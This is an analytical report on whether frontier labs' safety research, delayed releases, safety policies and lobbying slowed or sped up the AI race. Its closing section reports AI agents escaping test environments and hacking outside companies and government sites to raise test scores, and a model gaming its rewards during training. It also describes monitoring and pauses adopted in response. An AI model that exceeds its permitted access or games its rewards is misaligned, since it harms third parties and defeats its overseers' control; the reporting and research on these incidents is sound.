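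The choice of topics is better evidence, and it suggests academics followed the labs only partly. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are about deceptive models, keeping control of AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks, though these topics concern the dangers the labs warn about most often. The count leaves out workshops, preprints and companies' own reports, where a lot of this work appears. Still, academics seem to have picked subjects they could study with an available model and an automatic score. About 94% of the safety papers use automated measurements, and about 1% study people.

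Silva objects to the labs' agenda for a different reason, which is that safety papers rarely mention harm to people or social groups. Only 11% do, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and no safety paper names Black communities. Part of the gap arises because Silva classifies most work on social bias as ethics. But there is similar evidence in *LLLMs* (2025), which tracks research on the limitations of language models. Bias and fairness lost share of that research after mid-2023, while hallucination and alignment had risen and then levelled off. In Silva's count, ethics kept a steady 5–7% of all papers throughout, so safety did not simply displace it, although its share at the machine-learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

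The strongest evidence that labs lead safety research comes from citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model classified 1,178 of them as being about safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities, mainly for research on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

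It is harder to say that the labs' reputation for safety earned them those citations. Across all their research on generative AI, Anthropic's papers averaged 131 citations and the universities' papers 22, but Meta's averaged 196. The figure for Google DeepMind also includes the rest of Google. A few papers can also change the totals a great deal. For example, the InstructGPT paper seems to be missing from the data, and its 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Many people who cite that paper are using its method to build a better assistant, so even a citation to safety research can reflect an interest in capabilities.

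The labs' published work may also become a worse guide to their influence. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI research became less public between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, where competition may have been one reason. A lab that publishes less can still set the research agenda through its products, grants and job offers, which citation counts don't measure.

### Interpretability as a lab's research direction

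Mechanistic interpretability is the clearest case of a safety topic associated with one lab. Researchers in this area study the activity inside a neural network to explain how it arrives at its answers. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the activity hard to interpret. One popular method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent that activity at each moment as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers guess what each pattern stands for from the texts that trigger it. They then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's answers change as expected.

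Chris Olah did much to establish mechanistic interpretability at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The company gave this existing work a larger team, more computing power and a prominent place in its safety plans.

Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, when they made up about 0.5% of all papers. They suggest the count could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027, but when they tested their forecasting method on past data, only 27% of the topics it picked out went on to surge. Silva's broader category, which includes other work on understanding models, grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025. Its share of safety research fell from 56% to 33% over the same period, but the 2020 figure is based on only 34 papers.

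Anthropic's standing probably helped mechanistic interpretability grow, but topics without such a sponsor grew just as fast. Papers on state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models, rose from 11 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, a 3.8-fold increase, compared with 3.7-fold for mechanistic interpretability. The best-known of these models, Mamba, came from two university researchers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao. Interpretability also suits academics because they can do useful work on small models with little computing power. They need to see inside the model, which Anthropic doesn't let outsiders do with Claude, so many of the people it inspired have worked on models that Meta, Google and others let them download.

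This direction was worth encouraging if it makes AI safer, and the results have been mixed. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and then gave the technique lower priority. A method can reveal something true about a network and still be less useful than a simpler one. This result supports Marks's case for testing research on practical problems. It also shows why it helps to have more than one prominent lab, because a negative result from DeepMind can correct enthusiasm that began at Anthropic.

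Interpretability research can also help capabilities. When Gu and Dao tested Mamba, a new model design, one of their tasks came from Anthropic's research on how language models learn from examples in their prompts. Anthropic did that research to understand existing models, and it gave Gu and Dao a convenient way to check a new one. The contribution was small, but it came from a kind of safety research that seems far removed from building products.

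Strauss and colleagues think that commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk both shaped the companies' research, and that the philosophy later spread to universities. They regret this because they think it draws attention away from the harm that products already do. Someone who fears a catastrophe could accept the same account but welcome the labs' influence, since a lab that can draw researchers to language models can also draw them to research on controlling those models.

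Silva counted about 1,250 more safety papers accepted at the ten conferences in 2025 than in 2020, and about 12,000 more papers on everything else. Not all of those 12,000 papers advanced capabilities, and many had nothing to do with the labs. But if the labs inspired a large part of them, they would have done more to speed AI up than to make it safer, even if they also deserve credit for every additional safety paper.

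## Whether warnings and delayed releases dampen the race

A lab that doesn't want to draw more money and researchers into the race can try to attract less attention by releasing a model late, releasing it to only a few customers, or keeping quiet about what it has built. But a lab that withholds a model usually has to explain why, and if it says the model is too dangerous to release, it also implies that the model is powerful.

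When a lab warns that its new model has a dangerous ability, people who already trust the lab are likely to believe it, especially if the lab is turning away customers. Suppose a rival is eight months from the same ability, and the warning persuades its managers to buy enough extra computing power to get there in six. If the cautious lab withholds its own model for two months, the warning has brought the rival's release forward by as much time as the lab delayed its own.

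In the four best-documented cases, the labs differed in how much they withheld and how much they said about it:

| Case | What the lab withheld | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The larger versions | February to November 2019 | People could use it for fake news, spam and impersonation |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | The whole model | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in capabilities |
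| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | Nothing, although some people thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | General access | From April 2026, with a similar model on general release nine weeks later | Attackers could use it to break into software |

### GPT-2 and the first "too dangerous" headlines

OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a paper and samples of its writing, including a news story about unicorns that spoke English. At first the company released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Wired ran the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check how dangerous the full model was without access to it.

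Other groups built similar models while OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. In May 2019 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model of about the same size that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy of the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone who wanted a similar model could therefore have had one after six months, though OpenAI withheld its own until November. When OpenAI released it, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

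GPT-2's writing samples were impressive for their time, so we can't tell how much of the attention came from the warning. Google had released BERT a few months earlier without any warning, and researchers used it more widely than GPT-2. Microsoft invested while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, but Microsoft's executives had seen a private demonstration and didn't have to rely on the warning. The warning probably did more to make GPT-2 famous outside the field than to change what rivals built, although some rivals built larger versions of its design.

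### The first Claude, which Anthropic kept quiet about

Anthropic made no public announcement when it held back the first Claude, so no newspaper wrote about a dangerous chatbot. But it published a paper that spring on how to train such an assistant with human feedback. Rivals could learn much of the method from the paper, but not how the public would respond to the product.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told staff in November 2022 that they would have to launch one within weeks. If that is right, news of a model that Anthropic withheld partly to avoid a race helped speed up ChatGPT's release.

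Anthropic may still have delayed the race a little. If it had released Claude that summer and the public had taken to it as they did to ChatGPT, the surge in investment might have begun three to five months earlier. By waiting, Anthropic may also have lost its best chance to become the leading chatbot company. A commenter on *What just happened?* thought Claude could have become the chatbot their grandmother uses. The commenter said that if the decision happened as Amodei describes, it was one of the most consequential in the history of AI safety, but wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake.

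Ngo counts the decision to delay Claude's release among Anthropic's laudable moves. Another commenter wished that Anthropic had released Claude first, because many people never try a second chatbot. A delay of a few months looks worthwhile to someone who mainly fears acceleration, but it looks like a mistake to someone who thinks the public and politicians would have listened to Anthropic instead of OpenAI, and that Anthropic would have used that influence better.

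### Claude 3 and a promise that nobody wrote down

In 2022 Amodei said Anthropic should stay close to the state of the art, but shouldn't race ahead of other organisations or add to the excitement about giant models. Moskovitz, one of the company's first investors, reportedly understood from him that Anthropic was committed to avoiding any meaningful lead. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat GPT-4 and Google's best model on most of the usual tests.

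Critics considered this a broken promise, though GPT-4 was a year old by then, the lead was small, and nobody could point to a published commitment. People could also disagree about what "meaningful" meant. If Anthropic had ever meant to stay behind its competitors, it had given up that aim by June 2024, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and advertised it as raising the industry's standard for intelligence.

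The critics also pointed to Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, which raised the prospect of a lead that nobody could close. If Amodei told investors he wanted such a lead and told Moskovitz he would avoid one, he misled somebody, unless Anthropic planned to stay level with OpenAI while both companies pulled away from newcomers. A newcomer would struggle to raise money if the leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing a better model held in reserve. But the critics doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had agreed never to sell the best product.

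Three weeks after the Claude 3 launch, Amazon paid the last $2.75 billion of its promised investment. In May, OpenAI released GPT-4o and offered it to free users. Amazon had promised the money before the launch, and OpenAI would have been working on a new model anyway, so neither is good evidence that Claude 3 changed anyone's plans.

Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly explained his intention not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's staff and the alignment community could have responded properly when he began to push the frontier. A private understanding also can't slow rivals, because they can't match restraint they don't know about.

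### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system with a reputation for tight security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company wanted its partners to fix these flaws before attackers had similar tools, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

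The press and governments reacted quickly to the warning. Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Thomas Friedman put off writing about the war with Iran to discuss the model in the New York Times. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for how companies release new models. But many security specialists were calmer, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

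Sam Altman, whose own company had once withheld GPT-2, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he also thought the hype could help keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that by mid-May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing attack code, and that large companies and governments were clamouring for both. OpenAI had probably been working on its model before the warning, since five weeks is too short to develop one from nothing.

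On 9 June Anthropic put a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on general release. Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially deemed Mythos too dangerous to release this way. But Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a public test in which people spent over 1,000 hours trying to get round all the safeguards at once and failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards doing so in a brief trial. Anthropic gave a version of the same model without the hacking safeguards, called Mythos 5, only to selected partners.

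### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

The most thorough public assessment is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It distinguishes between two things an attacker needs to do: find a flaw in a program, and develop an exploit that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploits, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy for both models that their scores could hardly differ.

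The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

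Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". It judged the improvement in exploits to be real but the improvement in finding flaws to be unclear. The model's main advantages in finding flaws may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. AISI, the British government's testers, also found a step up, in a field that was already improving fast (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, whose video about the model had drawn complaints of alarmism, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50% in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

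If Mythos Preview really was seven months ahead of the trend, Anthropic could probably have withheld models of its class for more than nine weeks before most developers caught up. But a longer delay might not have kept the ability from attackers for much longer. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that models anyone can download were improving so fast that restricting one company's model was becoming pointless.

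### Caution, publicity or both

The flaws the model found are the first reason to think Anthropic's caution was sincere. When the company made its announcement, 99% of them still needed fixing, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so a general release would have helped attackers find unfixed flaws. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. Willison, who had no access to the model, found the risks credible and thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

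Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, took the other view. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he called the model only incrementally better than its recent predecessors and felt that "we were played". After the June release, he pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had leapt since the announcement. Anthropic had also reported in its security announcement that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of programming tests. The model's programming skill helps explain why it can find flaws, but a ranking against other companies' models is mainly useful to customers.

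Several of these facts fit both explanations. Anthropic's valuation rose that spring, but its revenue was also growing fast. A company might release a similar model after two months because it wanted publicity or because its safeguards were ready. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so the June release did not contradict its warning.

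Anthropic's internal records could help show how far caution explains its decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April. In June it rolled out Fable 5 gradually to subscribers because it wasn't sure it had enough computing power to meet demand. If it was just as short of computing power in April, it gave up few sales by withholding Mythos Preview, and the restriction is weaker evidence of caution. The records might also show whether staff decided how well the safeguards had to work before they tested them, and whether the company ever postponed the release because of a failed test. A lab's behaviour when caution clearly costs it money, or when a warning would embarrass it, is better evidence of caution than a warning that also makes its product look good.

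However, even a sincere warning can advertise a model, because rivals learn the same thing about its abilities whatever the lab's motives. Anthropic could have advertised less by briefing its partners privately and leaving out the programming scores, but then the public and many smaller software projects would have known less about a danger that affected them.

Public warnings can also slow the race by persuading governments to act. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to both new models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The order applied to Anthropic, which had given the warning, while its competitors could keep selling their models. There is little sign that the restriction slowed Anthropic's research. The company had a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview ready within nine weeks and sold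 it for less than half the price. The delay probably made software safer, but that does not mean it slowed the race.

### Restraint that nobody sees

Researchers can avoid advertising by not publishing. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared the results might help people build more capable AI. Ngo praises this as a sacrifice that larger organisations were rarely willing to make. But in 2020 MIRI announced that the research had largely failed to meet its hopes, and outsiders can't tell whether it had produced anything a rival could have used.

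Secrecy also has a downside for safety. Marks argues that alignment researchers often need to ask questions about capabilities, and that keeping the answers secret holds back science because others can't build on them.

Companies also keep secrets, but they usually have a commercial reason. Anthropic did not disclose the size, design, training data or training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*. When OpenAI withheld similar details about GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic worries that distillation could spread powerful abilities without safeguards, but blocking it also protects the company's business.

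Hiding how a model works slows competitors less if they can still see what it can do. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model, but rivals released reasoning models within months. To slow the race, a lab would have to hide both what its models can do and how it trained them, which is difficult for a company that needs customers.

Holding back is also difficult for individuals because, as Jan Kulveit described, people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle, and used the attention that former OpenAI researchers receive to warn about AI. Someone with even better foresight might never have joined, but Kulveit thinks hardly anyone would have noticed them. He doubts that most people can keep giving up money and status without gradually persuading themselves that the better-paid choice is harmless. He would rather change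 the rewards than rely on self-sacrifice.

Ngo replied that communities that do give credit for such restraint will be far more effective in the long run. He is willing for them to stay small and exclude people who can't keep making the sacrifice. He acknowledges that he gained money and prestige at OpenAI, and that readers should be more sceptical of his advice for that reason. His answer might work in a group whose members know each other well, but it is less useful to a young researcher who needs a grant from a stranger.

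A funder who wants to reward restraint also has to verify it. Anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept it quiet, and commenters on *What just happened?* noted that someone who turned down a lab job usually looks the same as someone who couldn't have got one. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of each idea, which is a short code computed from the idea's text. Other people can't work out the text from the code, but they can check that the two match if the author later reveals the text. Anthropic published hashes for many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found but nobody had fixed yet.

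The method suits software flaws because other people can test whether a flaw is real once they know the details, but it is harder to use for research ideas. A commenter who had considered the method said that proving an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which isn't worthwhile for someone who doesn't intend to use the idea. Another thought that having the idea is only a small part of the work of advancing capabilities. A third proposed giving people less credit when they do something harmful, instead of trying to reward them for doing nothing. That would be easier because everyone can see what a lab has released, but somebody would still have to estimate how much the release sped up its rivals.

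## Whether rivals copied the safety practices too

If rivals copy a leading lab's models, they may copy its precautions as well. Anthropic relies heavily on the hope of this "race to the top" to justify competing at the frontier. The longest record of whether it happens comes from frontier safety policies, the rules developers publish on the safeguards their models need at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at least eleven other companies have followed. But governments and outside experts were asking for such policies at the same time, so the order of publication doesn't show who persuaded whom.

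### Three policies in eight months

Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

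METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the three documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three developers planned to look for abilities that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or let a model act dangerously on its own. They generally planned to test models during training, before release and afterwards, and they all intended to explore some form of outside oversight. They differed more in how they graded models and in what they promised to do if the safeguards weren't ready:

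| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Grading | One safety level for the whole model | Low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories | A critical level of ability in each of four areas |
| If safeguards fell behind | Pause training | Don't release a model that is still "high", and stop developing one that is still "critical" | Put the model on hold or test it more closely |

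OpenAI also tracked how well its models could persuade people, and Google DeepMind tracked how far its own models could automate AI research. The companies seem to have adopted the same idea and worked out the details separately. This copying was looser than in the race to build GPT-3's successors, when several developers trained their models on almost exactly the same amount of text.

### Imitation or a common cause

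Anthropic (2026) counts the resemblance as a success and points out that both rivals adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. But the companies could all have been responding to something else, in which case they would have moved at about the same time whatever Anthropic did. Better evidence of imitation would be a rival that gave Anthropic's policy as its reason, copied an unusual detail of it, or changed plans it had already made.

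There is good evidence that the labs drew on a common source. In the 2025 edition of its comparison, METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, when it was part of a research centre that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a joint paper by researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Christiano's centre, came out in May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy. It proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to continue training or release them. People at all three labs therefore knew the central idea before any of the labs had a policy.

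Governments were also pressing developers for safety policies. Ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs. In late October, a week before the summit and five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out, OpenAI announced that it was working on what became the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have been responding to the summit, to Anthropic or to both.

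The case that government pressure led companies to adopt safety frameworks is stronger for those that adopted them later. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they set. They were due to publish by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before it, and Musk's xAI released a draft. A company that was only following Anthropic's example would have had no reason to choose that week.

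Four more companies later made the Seoul promise, which required only a written policy, bringing the total to 20. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had published policies and six that hadn't, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR didn't count as full frameworks for severe risks.

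Law has since become another reason for labs to have similar safety practices. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of the models and risks it covers from the Californian and European rules.

Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform these laws. If so, Anthropic may have influenced companies that would never have imitated it directly. Three developers had already shown that such policies were practical, which probably contributed to the Seoul promise too. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably still have published a policy by the Paris deadline. In that case, Anthropic's example brought OpenAI's policy forward by at most 14 months, unless the Seoul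 promise depended on Anthropic.

### The promise to stop

The most demanding part of Anthropic's original policy was its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it was hard to tell when a model had reached the levels of ability in its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, Anthropic might be unable on its own to meet the requirements for its most capable future models. It cited a report by the think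 tank RAND, which judged security against the most skilled state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic now distinguishes what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it is not bound to meet them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

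The news site Semafor quotes an executive who gave a blunter reason, saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". This comes close to conceding that the race to the top had failed on the point that mattered most. If rivals had made and kept an equally firm promise, Anthropic would not have had this reason to drop its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

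One reply is that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was worth little, and an honest plan is better. Anthropic says the promise also did some good inside the company, because having to meet its own standard pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

Companies had begun adding exceptions to their safety promises before Anthropic removed its own promises. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's clause closely resembles Anthropic's, and both include a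 promise to acknowledge the change publicly. Even so, OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, because companies in the same race have the same reason to want such a clause.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

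### What companies did in practice

Some safeguards spread in practice as well as in written policies. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on filters against chemical and biological weapons for a new model, and two months later OpenAI added similar protection to its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging such measures at other companies. But OpenAI's framework also called for stronger safeguards at that level of ability, and the two companies' models were improving at a similar pace.

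Other companies did less. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, and published one only the following month.

The best-known attempt to compare companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose reviewers grade each company on six criteria. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists these as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, against 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, both of which got a C. xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed.

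Some companies have improved. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta. Two years later, OpenAI had risen to a C and Meta to fourth place. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. This is what a race to the top should look like, at least between those two companies.

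However, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the same half-year that Meta rose. The top three companies are the three whose founders talked about the dangers of AGI from the start, so their practices may have spread mostly among people who already agreed with them. The index relies on public documents and what companies tell the reviewers, so its scores depend more on openness and good paperwork than on how safe the models are. Fortune (2025) reported that every company in the previous edition had received a D or an F on plans for keeping superintelligence under control.

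The institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Lobbying on safety laws

A lab that wants its rivals to be more careful can support laws that require them to be. Labs had their first major chance to do this in 2024 with California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talented people out of California.

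Anthropic took a position in between, offering in July 2024 to support the bill if legislators changed it, for example by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. Legislators made several of these changes. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

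Critics such as Ellen think Anthropic helped weaken the strongest safety bill in the country and then declined to endorse it properly. Anthropic said nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the law should hold companies responsible for bad outcomes instead of prescribing methods. Both accounts fit the letters. But Anthropic's middle position didn't persuade OpenAI, Google or Meta to drop their opposition to the bill.

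In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. The bill mainly requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

OpenAI has since changed its public position. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four Californian bills, including SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that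 it is working on safeguards governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy on reporting serious incidents.

OpenAI's positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can support standards for auditors while opposing a duty to hire one. Bores also has his own reasons for suspicion, because a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund has campaigned against him. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. If Anthropic's example has influenced its rivals' lobbying, the effect took about two years to show and is still far from complete.

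### The pauses of 2026

The summer of 2026 was a new test of whether rivals would copy safety practices, because this time OpenAI took the expensive precautions first. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

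Anthropic then searched its own records. Nine days later, it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website.

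Anthropic's search is unusually clear evidence of imitation, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. OpenAI's openness also helped Anthropic study the problem within weeks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on details that OpenAI had shared. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree, which suggests that flawed training tasks can contribute to such incidents.

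OpenAI's pause is harder to interpret. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so OpenAI was accepting a continuing demand on its computing power as well as a delay.

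Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called OpenAI's decision a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause.

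Anthropic says it paused after its own July incidents. It may have done so before it knew that OpenAI had paused, though the announcements make it look as if Anthropic followed. It had also taken precautions earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. Rivals couldn't have copied these steps at the time because Anthropic hadn't announced them.

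Pressure from employees may explain the pauses better than one company following the other's example. More than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI had also lost several safety leaders. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Employees whom a lab recruited by talking about safety may later expect it to act on what it told them.

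OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. News of the pause came while OpenAI was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company said it expected to have to stop again.

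Pachocki had written earlier that month that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei has since disclosed a delay to some of Anthropic's training, but it isn't clear that OpenAI's second pause caused it. It's also unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI paused anything, since a company can stop a training run for weeks without telling anyone, as Anthropic did. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that its rivals didn't fully match it, since OpenAI would have lost much less ground if everyone had stopped together.

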